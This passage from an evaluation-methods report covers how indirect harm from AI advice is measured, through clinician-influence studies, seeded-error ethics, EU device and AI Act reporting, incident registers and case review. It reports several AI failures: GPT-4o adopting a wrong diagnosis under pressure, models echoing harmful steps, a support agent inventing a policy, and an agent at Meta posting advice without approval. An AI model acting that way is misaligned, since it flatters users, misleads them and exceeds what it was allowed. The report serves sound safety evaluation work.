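A simulator that only asks questions and reacts to the answers also misses the user's influence on the agent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* measured this influence with 61 published medical cases. Each model received the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and proposed next steps, or with flawed suggestions that left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps an inexperienced clinician might take. The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

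Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because models could copy the diagnosis from the expert's list. Flawed input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro barely fell.

The models also repeated some of the harmful steps, though often inconsistently. The researchers ran each case 20 times, and their headline figures count a step as repeated if it appeared in any run. By that measure, models repeated an average of 32.1 per cent of the steps that could kill the patient. They repeated only 5.3 per cent of these steps in more than half of the runs.

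In another test, a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97 per cent of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but they also accepted just 26 to 28 per cent of valid corrections, while GPT-4o accepted all of them. A model that resists its users' mistakes may therefore be harder to correct when it is wrong.

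To test for this, evaluators should have some simulated users state a mistaken plan before the agent answers. How confidently they state it also matters. Three of the models regained most of the accuracy they had lost to flawed input when they were told that the clinician was unsure. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages as a customer, twice the human rate. A simulator that hedges this much might make the agent more likely to question the plan, so the test would underestimate how often the agent repeats a confident user's mistake.

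The study did not measure what clinicians did after a model repeated their mistake. If a doctor would have carried out a harmful plan anyway, a model that agrees with it causes no more harm than no advice would. But the model's agreement might stop the doctor from asking a colleague who would have caught the mistake. Only a study with real clinicians can measure how often that happens.

### How many people a study needs

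Estimating a follow rate takes fewer people than the size of the Oxford study might suggest. For independent responses, the number required is:

responses = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected follow rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. A reasonable value for p is 60 per cent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, people followed about 61 per cent of the wrong advice. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the calculation is:

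3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92.2, or 93 responses

It would be wasteful to recruit 93 people and show each of them one wrong recommendation. But several responses from the same person are not independent, since someone who follows one wrong recommendation is more likely to follow the next. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of responses by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation within persons

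With six wrong recommendations per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The study then needs about 185 responses, or 31 people. Giving each person 20 wrong recommendations would still require 23 people, and many of them would probably notice how often the system failed before they finished.

These numbers cover only wrong recommendations. Researchers seed errors so that they don't have to wait for natural ones. If a system were wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would need about 4,650 recommendations to get 93 natural errors, and each of the 31 people would have to work through about 300 recommendations to see six.

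Measuring excess error takes more people because the error rate without advice must be estimated too. If people make the error 60 per cent of the time with wrong advice and 30 per cent without advice, estimating the difference to within 10 percentage points takes about 58 people in each arm, again with six cases each. The cases should also vary between participants. If all 116 people saw the same six errors, the study would provide little evidence of how people respond to other errors.

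The cost of real participants depends mostly on who they are. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and took almost eight weeks to collect the data. Paying 31 engineers for an hour each would cost £2,480 at a hypothetical rate of £80 an hour. Wang and Hu's main tests of simulated users took about seven minutes on one specialised processor.

### The ethics of seeded errors

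A study of wrong advice usually requires some deception, because participants who knew which recommendations were wrong would not follow them. Researchers can limit the deception by saying in advance that the system sometimes makes mistakes, as Lyell and colleagues did. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment involved more deception, since the radiologists believed made-up suggestions came from a real AI product. A fuller warning is more honest but may distort the follow rate, so an ethics committee has to weigh the deception against the loss of accuracy in the measurement.

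Participants should be able to withdraw at any time, as they could in Seshadri and colleagues' study. Afterwards, researchers should debrief participants by identifying every seeded error and giving the correct answer. Otherwise, a member of the public might go home believing that a dangerous headache needs only rest, or an engineer might later use the wrong command at work. Researchers should also explain that the errors were designed to be convincing, because people may feel foolish for following them. If a company tests its own engineers, it should keep individual results from their managers, who might otherwise use them to judge performance.

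The test must also stop before anyone can be hurt. Researchers can record a prescription on an invented patient's chart, or let an engineer enter a command that the system then refuses to run. Anthropic took the second approach when it showed testers a dangerous command. Researchers can still measure the follow rate this way, but not the effect of later safeguards, such as a pharmacist who would have rejected the prescription. They therefore have to estimate the chance of damage separately, for example by running the command on a copy of the system.

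Researchers seldom plant errors in real patients' care, because the patients would bear the risk with no prospect of benefit. Consent would not remove that risk, and a safeguard that caught every error before treatment might change how carefully doctors checked for errors. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk, but these lack the stress and urgency of real illness. Researchers can get evidence from real care by studying errors they did not introduce, as Lindow and colleagues did with electrocardiograms.

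### When to use each

Evaluators should use simulators to rank versions of an agent and real participants to measure how often users follow its advice. Simulators can run thousands of tasks on every version, which is impractical with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

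That check matters most when two versions give harmful advice at similar rates. Suppose version A gives harmful advice in 20 of 500 tasks and version B in 16. If people follow both versions' advice equally often, B causes less harm. But if B is more persuasive, so that people follow 70 per cent of its harmful advice and only 50 per cent of A's, B causes 11.2 harms and A causes 10. If both follow rates lie between 50 and 70 per cent, one can be at most 1.4 times the other, so the ranking is secure only if one version gives harmful advice more than 1.4 times as often as the other. This assumes that the errors are equally severe and that they occur as often with simulated users as with real ones.

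The evaluator should measure the follow rate again whenever the model or the interface changes. A new model may write more convincingly, and a new interface may make its advice easier to accept. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 68 per cent of correct advice with one interface and 77 per cent with another. A repeat study with 31 people would detect only large changes, because when two estimates are each accurate to within 10 points, the difference between them is accurate only to within about 14. Detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent with reasonable confidence would take more people in both studies.

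Some updates do not need a new study straight away. If a company only replaces an outdated manual among the agent's sources, the agent will make fewer errors, but its answers will look much the same to users. The evaluator can rerun the simulator with the old follow rate and measure the rate again later, in case users have begun to check the agent's answers less because it is right more often.

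## Counting indirect harm after release

Once people use an agent for real work, evaluators no longer need to simulate users or plant errors in the agent's answers. But nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and evaluators rarely have a comparison group doing the same work without advice. They have to rely on reports of harm, studies of advice in use and reviews of individual cases. The rules for medical devices are a useful starting point because they already treat a doctor's reliance on a wrong result as a way for a device to cause harm.

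### Indirect harm in medical device rules

A laboratory test that gives the wrong blood group causes injury only when someone relies on the result for a transfusion. The EU's device regulators call this indirect harm in MDCG 2023-3, their guidance for manufacturers. The guidance's original examples, reproduced by the consultancy Casus Consulting, were misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, transfusion of inappropriate materials, and late, inappropriate or absent treatment. The regulators revised the guidance in November 2024, partly to clarify indirect harm from laboratory tests (Al-Faruque, 2024, *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR*). They revised it again in January 2025.

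Britain's MHRA has separate guidance for software. *Reporting adverse incidents involving Software as a Medical Device* describes events that manufacturers must report because they may cause indirect harm. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the guidance exists partly because software is more likely to cause harm indirectly than directly.

The regulators use the term "indirect harm" slightly more broadly than this report does. Their usage includes delayed diagnoses, which a scanner can cause by breaking down, without giving anyone advice. An evaluator using device reports to count harm from wrong advice would have to remove such cases.

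Device rules also cover some mistakes by users. The EU's legal definition of an incident, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If a confusing screen leads a nurse to misread a dose, the manufacturer cannot dismiss the event as the nurse's mistake.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

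The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction "indirectly" causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, which leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision (a commission error) that harms the patient. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify (an omission error).

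This test depends on what would have happened to one patient without the advice, while a no-advice arm estimates the same thing for a group. If the physician would have misread the image without the system, the provider could argue that the system did not cause the harm. The provider may have no good evidence either way, since nobody recorded what the physician thought before seeing the analysis.

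The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". Accepting wrong advice cannot by itself be such an error, though a provider might claim it is, because the two examples above count as incidents even though a doctor relied on the system's mistake. In the experiments on radiologists and medical students, following wrong advice was also common enough that a provider should expect it.

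Providers must report within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. An organisation using the system must inform the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours.

The misled physician example probably would not lead to an injury report under the AI Act. The Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches for AI systems that are medical devices, because device rules already cover injuries. Anyone counting indirect harm in European medicine would therefore need the reports filed under the device rules.

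The agent at Meta would probably fall outside the reporting duty, because agents that answer engineers' questions are not usually high-risk. Even a high-risk system that helped run a power grid could cause a ten-hour outage without triggering a report for disruption, because only irreversible disruption counts. The permanent loss of essential records would qualify.

None of this applies yet. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU adopted the postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidance on incidents was still a draft in late July 2026, according to the Future of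 Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Act covers harm caused "directly or indirectly" but doesn't require anyone to distinguish between the two. The OECD's definition of an AI incident uses the same words, so the OECD monitor could count the Meta case without recording the employee's part in it.

### Why reports do not give a rate

The US FDA keeps a public database of reported problems with medical devices, called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Sixteen per cent described actual harm, and 66 per cent described a hazard that could have led to harm.

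Problems with the device itself accounted for 93 per cent of the reports and problems with how people used it for 7 per cent. Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Device problems can also cause indirect harm, so the 7 per cent should not be treated as the share of indirect harm. If a device gives a wrong reading and a doctor believes it, the harm passes through the doctor even though the fault lies in the device. Data entering the device contributed to 82 per cent of events, more than any other factor, so some of the wrong outputs that clinicians saw may have come from poor images or signals.

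These percentages describe reports and cannot show how often devices cause harm. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose device A has 40 reports from 2 million uses, and device B has 10 reports from 100,000 uses. B has five times as many reports per use (10 per 100,000, compared with 2), even though A has four times as many in total. If users report one in 20 of the harms from A and half of the harms from B, the true rates are 40 per 100,000 uses for A and 20 for B, so A is more dangerous.

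Companies can usually count uses from their logs. It is much harder to find out what share of harms gets reported, and that share is probably lower for indirect harm than for direct harm. An engineer whose database vanishes while an agent is working on it knows what to report, but a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong reading may never learn that it was wrong. If the patient gets worse, the hospital may record a misdiagnosis without mentioning the software. A doctor who does discover the error may not report it for fear of being held liable.

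### A study of 695 agent incidents

Public registers of AI incidents have the same weakness. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, to study how interactions between people and agents fail. Together, the two registers held 3,754 records in June 2026.

The researchers searched the registers for incidents that involved any of 98 agent products, were tagged "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They checked each one against its news reports and excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 in which no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and a person, leaving 695.

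To see what the search had missed, they also checked 280 of the 2,775 other records and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 would belong, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two registers.

Wang and colleagues classified 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user was involved in each thing the agent did, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and the user mainly delegated, approved or watched. They observe that harm more often depends on a person acting on the agent's output when autonomy is low. But the 453 can't be used as a count of indirect harms, because it includes some direct harms and leaves out indirect harms at high autonomy. In one low-autonomy incident, an Amazon Alexa speaker played music at full volume at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it, without anyone having acted on its advice.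 In a high-autonomy incident, a support agent for the coding tool Cursor invented a company policy to explain a login fault, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions in response.

In 152 incidents, 114 of them at low autonomy, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In one, an A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte for an Australian government department contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The consultants had presumably relied on the AI's text, as the employee at Meta relied on the agent's answer.

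Undetected errors make up 25 per cent of the low-autonomy incidents and 16 per cent of the high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, because the registers contain only incidents that became public and do not show how common each failure is. They may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and cases covered by English-language journalists. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing newer systems with older ones. Every "undetected" error in the study was eventually detected by someone, so the registers cannot include wrong advice that nobody ever recognised as wrong.

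According to Wang and colleagues, neither register records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether anyone had to approve the action, whether the harm could be undone, or who suffered it. Researchers looking for indirect harm would also need a field for who carried out the harmful step. Without it, similar cases are hard to find. For example, the AI Incident Database page on the Meta case lists three "similar incidents", chosen by comparing text, all about self-driving cars.

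### Studies of advice in use

A study that follows everyone who receives advice avoids the problem of missing reports and can include a comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) did this for 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes and decisions during the visit and alerted them to possible errors. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

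These are net figures, like excess error in an experiment, so they could hide cases where a wrong alert led a clinician to change a correct decision. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, unsurprisingly, since most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether doctors in a trial in China were simply adopting an AI system's assessments. They randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients to see a specialist either with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA, which asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying it into their notes, and spent about 15 seconds on it.

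Tao and colleagues then trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The program did little better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" that doctors were not directly adopting the AI's content.

That conclusion is too strong. The program looked for general differences between two sets of notes, whereas automation bias matters only when the advice is wrong. The researchers had 576 notes on patients who used PreA. If its diagnosis was wrong for 5 per cent of those patients and the doctors followed half of the wrong diagnoses, only about 14 notes would be affected, and a program comparing hundreds of notes could easily miss them. The same specialists saw patients from both groups, so anything they learned from the reports could have influenced their notes on the other patients.

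Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of PreA's most valuable features. Tao and colleagues also compared the reports with the specialists' notes on history, diagnosis and tests. Across these three categories, the two agreed in 66 to 71 per cent of cases and disagreed in 3 to 6 per cent. The remaining notes were missing, so the specialists agreed with PreA in more than 90 per cent of the cases that could be compared.

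High agreement could mean that doctors deferred to PreA or that both were usually right. To tell these apart, researchers could let every patient use PreA but hide half the reports from the specialists. If specialists wrote down PreA's wrong diagnoses more often when they had seen the report, the difference would measure its influence. Cusacovich and colleagues used this design in their simulated consultations, and it would work just as well with real patients if the specialists could still ignore the report.

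Outside medicine, there are usually no notes to compare, so researchers have to ask people what they did. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute followed up 2,302 people, some of whom had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being showed no lasting improvement compared with a control group's. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, so the 75 per cent figure applies to mostly harmless advice. It also depends on people's memory and on what they count as following advice, since someone told to exercise more could truthfully say they had done so after one walk.

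Users sometimes return and describe what happened after they acted on an AI's advice, so conversations can contain evidence of harm. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can distort people's beliefs, values and actions. In some of them, users said they regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. This method can find harms that nobody would report to a regulator, and the number of conversations provides a count of uses. But it misses everyone who acted on the advice and never mentioned it again. People badly harmed by advice may be especially unlikely to return to the system, and people who still believe wrong advice have no reason to complain.

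### Reviewing individual cases

Companies and hospitals can count indirect harms more accurately by investigating individual cases. In an invented example, a hospital's AI system makes 50,000 recommendations in a year, and 200 of the patients involved are later injured.

| Question | Evidence | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice wrong, given what was known at the time? | Patient's chart, guidelines, two independent reviewers | 40 |
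| Did the person who made the decision see it? | Display logs, forwarded messages | 30 |
| Did it change the decision? | Earlier orders or drafts, the person's own account, decisions in similar cases without advice | 12 |
| Did the decision cause the injury? | Timing, usual course of the illness | 6 |

The wrong advice caused 6 of the 200 injuries, or 12 per 100,000 recommendations. If the hospital had counted every injury that followed wrong advice, it would have reported 40.

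To avoid hindsight bias, reviewers answering the first question should see the chart only up to the moment of the decision. The hospital should also include cases where nobody was injured, so that reviewers cannot guess the outcome.

When the system should have given a warning but did not, there is no warning to see, so the second question becomes whether the person was using the system and could reasonably have expected one. To answer the third question, reviewers should look for checks that the person normally makes but skipped this time.

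The third question is the hardest, because reviewers must judge what someone would have done without the advice. They should answer with a probability rather than yes or no. Suppose they think, in each of ten cases, that there is a 40 per cent chance the advice changed the decision. If only cases where influence was more likely than not were counted, the total would be zero, although the advice probably changed about four of the decisions. Adding up the probabilities gives a better estimate, if they are about right.

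A review that starts from injuries finds severe harms efficiently, but it can't show how often people follow wrong advice without causing harm, or how many injuries the advice prevents. It also misses injuries that nobody noticed. The hospital should also review a random sample of recommendations, including those that clinicians accepted. To find injuries that followed overrides, reviewers can search charts as Edrees and colleagues did.

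### What a report should contain

Many of these questions can't be answered months later unless someone recorded the evidence at the time. The table lists what a report of indirect harm needs and how much of it is public for the Meta incident.

| Field | Meta incident |
|---|---|
| Exact advice, and the version of the system that gave it | Not public |
| What correct advice would have been | Not public |
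| How the advice reached the person | The agent posted it on a forum without approval |
| What the person planned to do before seeing it | Not public |
| What the person did, and how closely it matched the advice | Followed the advice; details not public |
| Chance to check, and checks made | Knew the answer came from a bot; Meta suggested other checks would have helped |
| Who carried out the harmful step | The employee |
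| Harm, and who suffered it | Staff could see company and user data without authorisation |
| How long it lasted and whether anyone could undo it | Almost two hours; no evidence that anyone misused the data |
| Other safeguards that failed | Additional issues, which Meta did not specify |
| Number of similar answers the system gave in the same period | Not public |

The missing entries are needed to calculate a rate or to judge whether the employee would have made the same mistake without the agent. Meta may well have most of this information internally. To protect its staff and secrets, a company could publish totals, such as the number of wrong answers that people acted on, without describing individual cases.

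Some of the evidence can disappear quickly, since companies update agents often and may delete logs. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The Commission's draft gives changing log files as an example of such an alteration. A company whose agent falls outside the Act could adopt the same rule by saving the agent's version, its sources and the conversation before fixing the fault.

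### Choosing how many cases to review

Reviewing every piece of advice is practical only when there are few users. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that deals with this by reducing review in stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been allowed to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and similar products. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Physicians then review decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

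If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. With no errors, that limit would be 3 per cent after a first stage of 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500 patients. A limit of 0.6 per cent may be low enough for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild. It would be far too high for a drug that could kill a patient if wrongly prescribed, so the earlier stages would have to last much longer.

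The rule assumes that the reviewers notice every error. In the first stage, the physician sees the AI's choice before approving or rejecting it, so automation bias could make the system look safer than it is. A second physician could choose treatments for some of the patients without seeing the AI's choices, which would reveal how many errors the first physician missed.

Weekly samples are better at confirming that a system is still working than at catching a new fault quickly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 per cent were wrong, they would have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error in a given week. A company that changes the model should therefore return to the first stage, since the earlier results came from a system that is no longer in use.

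The same stages would suit an agent that advises engineers, but reviewers would also have to find out what the engineer did with each sampled answer and what happened to the system. They can judge whether an AI chose well by checking its prescription, but they can't tell from an agent's answer alone whether anyone acted on it. Reviewers should keep the riskiest kinds of answer under full review the longest, as in an audit of permission prompts.
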